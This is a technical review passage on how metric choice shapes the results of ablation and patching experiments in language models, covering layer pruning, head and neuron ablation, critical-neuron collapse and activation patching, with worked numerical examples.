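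Fine-tuning can also train the model on the tasks used to test it. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned pruned versions of Llama3-8B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 83.8 percent with 12.5 percent of layers removed and 84.6 percent with 31.2 percent removed. On HellaSwag, these models scored about 95 percent, whereas removing only layer 19 without fine-tuning had left the model at 72 percent. The flat curve after fine-tuning therefore measures how well a shortened network can learn these tasks more than how much of its original ability survived. Beyond about 40 percent pruning, fine-tuning no longer brought the decision margin above zero.

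Some abilities recover only partly, even after training aimed directly at them. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K-style solutions written by the intact models. This raised Llama's score from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the intact model. In their tests, Minitron, a Llama model trained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed, was still poor at simple arithmetic. Similarly, healing on web text might repair the loss but not exam accuracy because common patterns of language are easier to relearn than whatever the exam requires. Gromov and colleagues leave that question open.

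They also tried deleting the deepest layers, keeping only the last, instead of searching for the most similar ones. Without healing, this did far more damage to Llama-2-70B. Accuracy fell quickly towards chance, and the loss rose steeply even after small cuts. After healing, the two methods had almost identical loss curves, which no longer showed how much the choice of layers had mattered to the original network.

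## Removing single attention heads and neurons

Removing one attention head or neuron usually does much less damage than removing a layer, because a model has so many heads and neurons. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and Llama-3-8B has roughly 14,000 neurons in each layer. Accuracy often doesn't reflect such small effects, especially on tasks the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

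### Accuracy with no room to move

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on two tasks. In the copying task, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. It got 99.5 percent of these right. In the arithmetic task, it had to add two numbers between 1 and 20. It got none right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task, a large loss would lower accuracy, but a drop in confidence that left every top choice unchanged would not.

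The log-probability of the correct answer can rise or fall on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.44, even though accuracy was nearly perfect. Huang zeroed each head in turn on half of the copying examples, chose the five heads with the largest effects, and measured them again on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. A drop of that size lowers a probability of 0.44 to about 0.29, which can still be higher than any other word's probability if the rest is spread over many words. Huang reports accuracy only for the intact model, so we don't know how much of this damage would have failed to show up in accuracy.

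The five heads were not clearly specific to copying. Removing one also raised the loss on arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, leaving a difference of 0.14 nats between the tasks. About 8 percent of random sets of five heads showed a difference at least that large. In a rerun with 500 examples per task instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.06, and about 27 percent of random sets matched or exceeded it. The same test did find task-specific heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. Four of GPT-2's five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect almost all of the network's later computation.

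The arithmetic result is also hard to interpret because the intact model's log-probability was −7.44, much worse than the −3.66 it would get by guessing evenly among the 39 possible sums. A further drop might mean that the model has become less likely to output a number at all. A continuous metric can detect a change when accuracy is zero, but that change may not involve the ability the task is meant to test.

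Huang's audit of existing code also found an ablation procedure that did not remove the intended head, an error that no choice of metric would have corrected. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The faulty code zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removed a little of every head's output. Its estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two sets of estimates had no top-five heads in common.

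### Neurons that each add a little to an answer

Arithmetic in larger models is the best-studied candidate for a bag of heuristics. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" whose answers fit in one token, in Llama3-8B and three other models. It found neurons that respond to simple numerical patterns and raise the logits of matching answers. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

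To find out which parts were enough to do the arithmetic, they replaced everything outside a chosen set of components $c$ with its average activation. They scored the result by its "faithfulness":

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here $NL$ is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, $M$ is the intact model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component averaged. A set of attention heads and MLP layers scored 0.96 on average. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep the score high.

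Faithfulness behaves differently from both accuracy and the margin. In this invented example, the highest-scoring wrong answer has a logit of 20 throughout, and averaging every component would leave the correct answer with a logit of 12.

| Logit of the correct answer | Margin | Accuracy | Normalised logit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
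| 19 | −1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 17 | −3 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 12 | −8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Faithfulness stays at 1 as long as the answer is right, however small the margin, and declines gradually once the answer is wrong. Steady damage therefore produces a flat stretch followed by a slope, with no sudden drop. The number of right answers also can't be worked out from a score of 0.96, which could mean that 4 percent of prompts have failed completely or that the correct answer has fallen slightly behind a rival on every prompt. Nikankin and colleagues read the score as accounting for 96 percent of the model's performance, which is more than the formula can support.

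Nikankin and colleagues then measured how ablation affects accuracy. For each type of heuristic, they zeroed all of its neurons and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. The model had originally answered all of these prompts correctly, so accuracy should have started at 100 percent, but the starting figure given for the fitting prompts is 95 percent. Accuracy on those prompts fell by 29 points on average, and for most heuristics it fell less on the other prompts. They explain the incomplete drop partly by the other heuristics that still support each answer.

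If the removal simply lowers margins, the 29-point figure means that about three in ten of these prompts had a margin smaller than the amount removed. It does not measure how much the neurons contribute, and the two groups of prompts may have started with different margins.

Testing only prompts the model answered correctly before the ablation adds another distortion, since accuracy on them can only fall. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 prompts correctly, and an ablation makes 70 right answers wrong and 70 wrong answers right. Overall accuracy stays at 70 percent, but accuracy on the selected prompts drops from 100 to 90 percent. Comparing fitting prompts with other prompts removes some of this bias, because both groups were selected the same way.

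Testing only prompts that the intact model answers correctly distorts the results less if removals never raise margins. Accuracy on those prompts then equals accuracy on all prompts divided by its starting value, so a fall from 70 to 35 percent becomes a fall from 100 to 50 percent. The damage looks larger but not more abrupt, because the largest step still accounts for the same share of the total fall.

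In another experiment, Nikankin and colleagues removed, for each prompt, neurons whose heuristics applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

This is good evidence that the neurons matter, but the steep fall is not evidence that the prompts rely on a shared part. Suppose there are 100 kinds of prompt, each relying on its own 25 neurons. Removing the 25 neurons that each prompt relies on makes every prompt fail, but permanently removing any one of these sets makes only one kind fail. The matched curve removes different neurons for different prompts, so it could fall steeply even if the model were purely a bag of heuristics.

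Independent heuristics can also look interdependent when researchers score them by the margin. Suppose the correct answer is 158. One neuron adds 2 to the logit of every number from 150 to 159, another adds 2 to every number ending in 8, and all other contributions are equal. The answer 158 gets 4 and its nearest rivals get 2, so the margin is 2. Removing either neuron creates a tie, which reduces the margin to zero and makes that neuron seem indispensable. Removing the other then leaves the margin at zero. The logit of the correct answer falls by 2 with each removal, which correctly shows that the two neurons contribute equally.

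The number of neurons is also a poor guide to the margin. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. More heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower on those prompts.

The same model has three attention heads that serve all four arithmetic operations. Each head copies one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position, where later neurons use it. Removing one of these heads could damage every calculation, however independent the neurons are. An ablation curve for arithmetic could therefore suggest either a bottleneck or a bag of heuristics, depending on which parts the researcher removes.

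### The same neurons in symbols, code and words

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for neurons that do the same arithmetic in different formats. They gave three Llama-3 models each problem as symbols, as Python code and as a word problem, ranked the neurons for each format, and selected those near the top of all three lists. Removing these shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough for faithfulness close to the full model's.

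They again used the normalised logit and kept only prompts that the models answered correctly. The score therefore starts at its maximum and cannot fall until some answers become wrong. This selection also gives each format a different set of problems. Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered 21 percent of the multiplication problems in symbols but 73 percent in code, so the symbolic results cover only the fifth of problems that it could solve in that form.

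In another experiment, Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Here the selection effect runs in the opposite direction, because accuracy starts at zero and can only rise. But copying random neurons corrected almost nothing, so selection alone doesn't explain the result.

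Three formats depend on the shared neurons, so the neurons could be a bottleneck. Removing the whole set at once wouldn't test this, because it would ruin arithmetic whether the neurons hold one common state or hundreds of separate rules. The neurons would have to be removed in parts, to see whether each part affects all problems or only those that fit its rule.

### Othello-GPT and the legality of the top move

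Some of Othello-GPT's neurons respond to board patterns that make a certain move legal. Researchers ablated these neurons one at a time and measured the probability of that move. In layers 3 to 6, the probability fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and the other squares gained about 0.03 points each. In layer 7, the last layer, ablation raised the probability by an average of 15 points, so those neurons normally lower it. That makes sense for a network that does best when it favours no legal move over another.

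If the researchers had checked only whether the network's top move was legal, they would probably have found nothing. Suppose a position has ten legal moves, each with a probability of 0.10. Lowering one move's probability by 1.5 percentage points leaves it at 0.085, and the other nine still rank above every illegal move. Raising it by 15 points instead makes it the top choice at 0.25. The top move is legal in both cases, so the score is perfect even though the two kinds of neuron have opposite effects.

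Both changes would affect cross-entropy loss, but the loss would not show their direction. If the other nine moves share the difference equally, the loss rises by about 0.001 nats in the first case and 0.07 in the second. Averaging over many positions where the neuron is inactive would shrink these increases.

The legality of the top move would be especially misleading in a cumulative experiment, since the network needs to find only one legal move. Suppose ten moves are legal, each depends on its own rule, and the network plays a legal move as long as any of the ten rules survives. If researchers remove rules at random, the expected results are:

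| Rules removed | Legal moves still recognised | Top move legal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

The middle column changes linearly, as one would expect from a set of independent rules. The last column stays nearly flat until most of the rules are gone, then drops sharply. A reader who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the network had lost its internal board.

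### Removing heads one after another

In cumulative experiments, researchers usually rank the heads, then remove them starting with the highest-ranked. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) did this in Llama3-70B on a task where the model has to infer a rule such as ABA or ABB from two examples and complete a third. The paper identified three types of attention head that appear to work in sequence. The first converts words into abstract roles, the second predicts the next role, and the third retrieves the word that fills it.

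They removed each of the three types of head separately, strongest first, and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, a single token, on 20 prompts. The probability fell rapidly to zero for every type. As a control, they removed the lowest-ranked heads from the same layers, and had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same effect.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter score, exact match on GSM8K. They ranked heads by how much their activity combines information across heads rather than preserving information that the heads already share. Removing the "composition-oriented" heads first did the most damage, removing random heads did less, and removing the "preservation-oriented" heads first did the least.

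In both studies, some heads matter much more than others, but the two sets of curves can't be compared directly. The studies differ in their tasks, models and rankings, and exact match over a long solution distorts steady damage differently from the probability of a single token. Within each study, comparing removal orders is more informative than looking at the steepness of any one curve, since the metric and task are the same for every order.

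Removing the strongest heads first is a good way to show that a ranking works, but it favours an early drop, so it is less useful for finding out whether damage is naturally gradual.

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on completing patterns, such as AAABAAA with B. They ranked heads in five ways, including by estimated effect on the correct answer and by resemblance to human brain recordings, and added five random orders. After each removal, they stored the logit and probability of the correct answer, the top two logits, the KL divergence from the intact model, and accuracy. Their main curves show only accuracy, but the stored values are enough to compare these metrics at every step and to calculate the margin for every prompt.

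In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the largest estimated effect (2.4 percent of all heads) lowered accuracy from 71.5 percent to below 25 percent. Removing 800 lowered it to zero, while removing 800 heads at random left it slightly below 50 percent. The questions offer four options, but the model had to rank the correct word above every other token in its vocabulary, so a score of zero could mean that its top-ranked token was no longer any of the four options. The stored logits for the four options would show whether it still ranked the correct one above the other three.

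The largest single drop is not a fair measure of abruptness for these curves, because the intervals between tests are too uneven. Pinier and colleagues tested the models after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 removals, and continued at growing intervals up to 5,120. In one interval they removed 45 heads, going from 80 to 125, and in another they removed 1,200, going from 2,000 to 3,200.

In a separate test on the same model, which removal did more harm depended on whether harm was measured by accuracy or log-probability. Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols and compared the result with removing random sets of 25 heads, a number chosen to give a similar loss in log-probability.

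| Heads removed | Loss in log-probability (nats) | Loss in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | 0.059 | 5.5 |
| 25 random heads, average of five sets | 0.090 | 3.8 |

Removing the random sets did more damage than removing the repetition heads by log-probability, but less by accuracy. This may be because the repetition heads mattered most on prompts with narrow margins, while the random sets lowered the probability on prompts that the model got right by a wide margin or already got wrong. The reversal may also be chance, since with 200 prompts the difference in accuracy is only three or four answers, and the accuracy loss from the five random sets ranged from zero to 8.5 points.

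Pinier and colleagues also trained a classifier to read the pattern from the activations of later heads. The classifier still identified the pattern on every prompt after they removed the repetition heads. The model had lost accuracy even though the pattern could still be read from those activations.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can partly make up for a missing component, and researchers call this the Hydra effect. The network's weights stay the same, but the later layers produce a different output because they receive a different input.

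Backup heads are not the only cause. A later component that normally suppresses an answer may suppress it less when the evidence for that answer weakens. The suppressing neurons in Othello-GPT's last layer could work like this, which might be one reason removing an earlier neuron changed the move's probability by only 1.5 points. The final normalisation can also partly offset a removal. It divides the residual stream by its overall size, so if the removal makes the stream smaller, the remaining contributions count for more.

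To see how compensation changes a curve, suppose ten heads each add 1 to a margin of 6, and a backup head replaces 70 percent of whatever is lost, up to 2.1.

| Heads removed | Margin without a backup | Margin with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 9 | −3 | −0.9 |

With a backup, each of the first three removals lowers the margin by 0.3, and each later one lowers it by 1. The curve falls slowly at first and then steepens, even though the ten heads contribute equally. The bend is in the margin itself, so replacing accuracy with a continuous metric would not remove it. It reflects a real property of the network, but that property is the backup's limited capacity, not a bottleneck.

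Removing the backup can also cause a sudden drop. If researchers remove it after three of the ten heads, the margin falls from 5.1 to 3.0, seven times the drop from each earlier removal. Removing it first doesn't change the margin. A ranking based on removing heads one at a time would therefore put the backup last and give each of the ten working heads an effect of 0.3, although removing all ten lowers the margin by 7.9.

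This complicates the control in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Low-scoring heads may do nothing for the task, or they may be backups that matter only once the main heads are removed. In either case, removing the low-scoring heads while the main heads remain would do little harm. Removing both groups together would help distinguish the two cases.

Researchers can measure compensation by ablating a component twice, once normally and once with every later component held at its activations from the intact run. In the example, removing one head would cause damage of 0.3 in the normal run and 1 with later components held fixed, so the backup compensates for 0.7. Wang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2 used a similar restriction to stop replaced components from affecting one another.

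Zhang and colleagues removed whole layers and measured how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed, relative to its normal size. Removing middle layers had the largest effects. But a later layer's output can change because the layer is compensating or because it is failing, and this measure doesn't distinguish the two. To do that, one would have to check whether the change raises or lowers the margin of the correct answer.

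## Collapse after the removal of a few neurons

Some language models stop producing meaningful text when researchers set three or four neurons to zero. This is the best evidence that a sudden failure can be real rather than a product of a threshold metric. But studies of this collapse usually report perplexity, which grows exponentially with the loss and so makes failures look later and steeper than they are.

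The rise in loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio of perplexity after the removal to perplexity before it. A tenfold rise in perplexity therefore adds 2.3 nats to the loss, and a thousandfold rise adds 6.9.

### Masking three or four neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons in 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added strong random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity on a 30-token text rose at least tenfold. Most of the neurons they found are outputs of an MLP's last matrix, so each is one coordinate of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

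The search needed between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. These are four of the results on Wikipedia text, with the loss calculated from the perplexities:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 | 7.7 |
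| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 | 2.6 |

The damage is much milder in Qwen2.5-32B than in the other models. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise in perplexity instead, zeroing 1,000 neurons in this model was not enough. Gemma-7B has the worst damage. Its perplexity exceeds the roughly 256,000 it would get by guessing evenly among all its possible tokens, so the damaged model gives almost all of its probability to wrong tokens rather than spreading it evenly.

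Three of the largest models scored zero on all seven benchmarks after the masking, even on multiple-choice questions, so they had stopped giving valid answers. Llama-3.3-70B answered every sample question with a string of slashes.

Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models to see how the collapse develops. The table shows the results for one order of removal.

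| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity, 1 billion parameters | Loss (nats) | Perplexity, 3 billion parameters | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 2.89 | 13.5 | 2.60 |
| One | 18.5 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 2.62 |
| Two | 19.6 | 2.97 | 14.2 | 2.65 |
| Three | 24.9 | 3.21 | 18.6 | 2.92 |
| Four | 1,585,571 | 14.28 | 386,563 | 12.87 |

The curve is still abrupt when damage is measured by loss. The fourth removal accounts for 97 percent of the rise in loss in both models. The order of removal hardly matters, since the last neuron removed accounts for at least 92 percent of the rise in all 24 possible orders.

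Steady damage that only looks late because of the metric can't explain these results. Loss can create that appearance because it stays flat while margins are large. But to add 11 nats at the last step, steady damage would have to reduce the margins by roughly 11 units with each neuron removed. The intact model would then have to be almost certain of every token, which its loss of 2.89 nats rules out.

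A single example from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model supports this. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron zeroed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. The log-odds fell by 1.2 at the second removal and by 12.0 at the third.

Removing whole neurons allows no step smaller than one neuron, but Qin and colleagues also scaled down the critical neurons' activations together in two 70-billion-parameter models.

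| Activation, relative to normal | Llama-3.3-70B perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | DeepSeek 70B perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 0.00 | 7.90 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 0.09 | 9.91 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 5.98 | 11,940 | 7.31 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 13.45 | 21,948 | 7.92 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.8 | 1.54 | 126 | 2.76 |

Halving these activations does little damage to either model, but reducing them further quickly makes both worse. In the DeepSeek model, 90 percent of the rise in loss comes between 0.5 and 0.3 of the original activations. In Llama, only 44 percent comes in that range, and most of the rest comes between 0.3 and zero. Without tests between these points, it isn't clear whether the loss jumps or follows a steep slope, but Llama's collapse does look more gradual with a finer step.

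Qin and colleagues also checked whether numerical error caused the collapse. Perplexity was almost identical at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision, and no activation became infinite or undefined, which rules out rounding and overflow.

Their checks on the normalisation layers are less convincing. They report that normalisation values changed by exactly zero, which is odd when the network's output changed completely. They could have got this result by measuring the layers' learned scale weights, which masking doesn't change, or the size of the normalised vector, which is nearly constant by design. They also removed normalisation from one layer at a time and found that the masked model still collapsed, but they don't report how the unmasked model performed without that layer's normalisation.

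### Gradual and sudden failure in vision-language models

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found similar neurons in two models that describe images. They count a collapse when perplexity rises at least tenfold from one step to the next and the CLIP score, which measures how well a description matches its image, falls to 22 or below. Random pairings score up to about 22. In one table caption, they describe a stronger, thousandfold rise, but the table includes a 518-fold rise (6.2 nats). Elsewhere they count a 31-fold rise (3.4 nats) as a collapse.

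Zeroing four neurons made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse, and the four were the same for all ten kinds of object tested. Its loss rose by 8.2 to 9.0 nats. In InstructBLIP, collapse required masking between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons in the same type of MLP output, depending on the object.

The InstructBLIP experiment zeroed neurons 100 at a time, which is too coarse to show whether a change is abrupt. If zeroing each neuron added only 0.023 nats to the loss, perplexity would still rise tenfold in one step. The rule also compares each step with the one before, so it can only find collapses that look sudden at the chosen step size.

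The CLIP score also fell before perplexity jumped. In one LLaVA experiment, the score dropped gradually from 31 to 21 over the first four removals, while perplexity stayed stable until the fifth. By the time perplexity jumped, the model's descriptions already contained unintelligible fragments and matched the images no better than chance.

### A network that falls back on one rule

A damaged network can also fail by applying one fixed rule to every input. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out when this should happen. The theory covers a network that has to choose between two rules, such as reading a symbol as it stands or decoding it first. It writes the network's internal state $F(x)$ on input $x$, and the score $s(x)$ that decides between the rules, as

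$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad s(x) = \psi(F(x)) + b$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly it is present for that input. Khemais calls each such pair a carrier. $F_0$ is the rest of the computation, $\psi$ is a linear function, and $b$ is a constant. The network applies rule A if $s$ is positive and rule B if $s$ is negative.

The theory assumes that the carriers' contributions add up to a linear score, that removing some carriers leaves everything else unchanged, and that the decision depends only on the score's sign. It also assumes that the carriers span only a few directions, although the proofs hold without this assumption.

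For example, one input might need rule A and have a score of 4.5, while another needs rule B and has a score of −3.5. If a removal shifts the two scores equally in opposite directions until they match, both end at their average, 0.5, and the network applies rule A to both. The theory therefore predicts that the network will still get the first input right but will wrongly apply rule A to the second, whichever set of carriers was removed.

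The theory does not predict a jump in the score. If four equal carriers produce the difference, removing them one by one moves the second input from −3.5 to −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The score changes steadily, but the decision changes only at the fourth removal, as with any threshold metric.

Khemais tested this on five small transformers trained to look up a symbol's partner in a short list. One marker meant the symbol was plain, and another meant the network first had to undo a fixed substitution. In one network, removing a single direction from an attention head made the network wrongly undo the substitution on 93 percent of plain inputs, while it still got 96 percent of the substituted ones right.

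Also removing part of the same layer's MLP reversed the error. The network classified 98 percent of the substituted symbols as plain and nearly all the plain inputs correctly. Under the theory, this reversal cannot happen if both removals meet its conditions. Khemais's measurements show that the second removal did not, because it shifted the two scores unequally. The assumption that removals leave everything else unchanged is also false here, since removing the head changes the MLP's input.

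Khemais then tested 39 ablations across the five networks. The conditions held closely enough to guarantee a collapse onto the predicted rule for 10 percent of the input pairs, but 44.5 percent collapsed onto it. The theory's predictions were worse when the removed parts interacted more strongly, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The correlation was −0.90 on a second task with a different architecture. A cutoff that had separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 of the 39 ablations failed on the full set.

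The evidence from a model trained on ordinary language is mixed. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on five examples of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Most showed the collapse, but at least one showed it weakly or not at all.

### Lost content or lost stability

The small transformers mostly kept giving sensible answers. In one of them, 99.3 percent of answers to the substituted inputs after an ablation were either correct or the predicted misreading. This suggests that the network lost the information about which rule to apply. Strings of slashes suggest a more general breakdown. The removed neurons may have held content that many tasks need, or they may have kept activations in the range that later layers can process. Only in the first case would they be a bottleneck in the sense of a world model.

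In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that two activations at the first token in LLaMA2-13B are more than a thousand times larger than is typical. Setting both to zero raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, an increase of 7.1 nats in loss. Setting them to their average values left perplexity at 4.88. The model depends on these activations being large, but their exact values carry almost no information about the input.

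The large values draw later layers' attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces both effects to one layer, where the first token's activation suddenly grows and becomes nearly the same for every input.

The critical neurons may be the ones that create and later cancel these massive activations. In LLaVA, whose language model derives from LLaMA2-7B, two of the four neurons are in the second layer and two are in the second-to-last. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in two coordinates at the second layer and fade near the end. Reversing the sign of the critical neurons, which preserves their size, did much less damage than zeroing them. Qin and colleagues also found the same neurons regardless of the text or language, as expected if the neurons serve the same function on every input.

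Ranking neurons by the size of their activations worked poorly in Qin and colleagues' tests, which counts against this explanation, although Lu and colleagues found LLaVA's critical neurons with such a ranking. Neither study replaced the neurons' activations with their averages, so the question remains open.

A collapse limited to some tasks can also come from lost stability. In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) zeroed 12 of about 1.35 million MLP dimensions in a Qwen model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.9 to 0.8 percent, while the average on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8 to 56.7. Attention to the first token fell by about 70 percent in the middle layers. They suggest that long answers depend on this attention sink much more than one-token choices do. Someone who saw only the GSM8K result might conclude that the 12 dimensions held the model's knowledge of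 arithmetic.

Three replacements for the removed activations would help to tell content from stability:

| Replacement | If the part holds shared content | If the part only provides stability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Large damage | Large damage |
| Its average value | Large damage | Little damage |
| Its value on another input | Answers shift towards the other input | Little damage |

The average has to come from the same token position. If an activation is −1,277 at the first of 4,096 tokens and near zero at the rest, its average over the whole text is about −0.3, so inserting that average is almost the same as zeroing the activation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) separates starting positions from later ones for this reason.

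*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared zeroing a component's output with replacing it with the output from another factual prompt. It measured the squared change in the margin between the correct answer and a chosen wrong one. By this measure, replacing the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing it, as one would expect of a component that carries content. In late MLP layers, the two effects were nearly equal or zeroing had the larger effect.

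A further control would leave the critical neurons at zero but restore the first token's usual massive activations in a later layer. If the model recovered, it would have needed the neurons mainly for stability. By contrast, replacing a board representation like Othello-GPT's with an average board should ruin the predictions. Brodjian and colleagues have already shown that when they inserted a different board after the middle layers, the predictions followed it.

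## Comparing metrics on the same intervention

Scoring the same damaged networks with several metrics is the most direct way to see how much of a result comes from the metric. Interpretability researchers have mostly compared metrics that track one answer and its competing answers, while compression researchers have compared metrics that measure how much the whole output differs from the intact model's.

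### Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. The corrupted run uses an altered prompt such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the altered prompt again, but with one component's activation taken from the clean run. If patching makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

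Resample ablation copies activations in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. If an answer needs two components, ablating either one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect. A component can therefore look unimportant in a restoring experiment and cause a sharp drop in an ablation curve.

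Zhang and Nanda compare three metrics. One is the rise in the probability of the clean answer between the corrupted run and the patched run. Another is the reduction in KL divergence from the clean run's output. The third uses the logit difference, $LD$, which is the logit of the clean answer ("Paris") minus that of the corrupted prompt's answer ("Rome"):

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

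The logit difference is like the margin, except that the rival is fixed in advance and may not be the strongest. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the difference, and 1 means the patch fully restored it.

### Probability and logit difference on the same patches

Earlier work had located factual recall at the subject's last token, such as "Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the result by the same sum for the middle subject tokens.

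| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with another | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, the position with the larger total effect depends on the metric. A ratio below 1 means that the middle tokens had the larger effect. The ratios compare totals over layers, not the largest single effects, and the overlapping windows count most layers several times. A ratio of 4.33 therefore doesn't mean that the last token holds about four times as much information.

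The curved relation between logits and probability could produce a gap of this size. With two options, for example, suppose corruption leaves the logit margin at −4, patching one position raises it to −2, and patching another raises it to 0. The second patch has twice the effect of the first in logits. But probability rises from 0.018 to 0.12 after the first patch and to 0.50 after the second, so the second has almost five times the effect in probability.

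Heimersheim and Nanda classify metrics as continuous or discrete, and as linear or exponential in the logits. Logit difference is continuous and roughly linear, probability is continuous but exponential, and accuracy is discrete. For exploring a network, they prefer a continuous, linear metric, because each component's measured effect is then roughly proportional to what it adds. Accuracy can be a good choice for confirming that a proposed set of components does the task. There they expect a nearly yes-or-no result, and all the metrics should agree.

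Probability can also miss components that harm the right answer. Zhang and Nanda looked for such components in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Two attention heads are known to lower the score of the correct name. After corruption, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, just below the detection cutoff of 0.027. A stronger corruption reduced the starting probability to 0.0005. Neither head was then detectable by probability, although both were detectable by logit difference.

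This floor comes from starting in the corrupted run. The intact model gives the correct name a probability of 0.48, so that probability can still rise substantially when a researcher ablates a harmful head.

The metrics disagree less about the most important components. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 small a range of years starting in 1745, which it had to complete with a later year. They found three helpful heads by probability, four by KL divergence and five by logit difference. Each longer list contained all the heads on the shorter ones.

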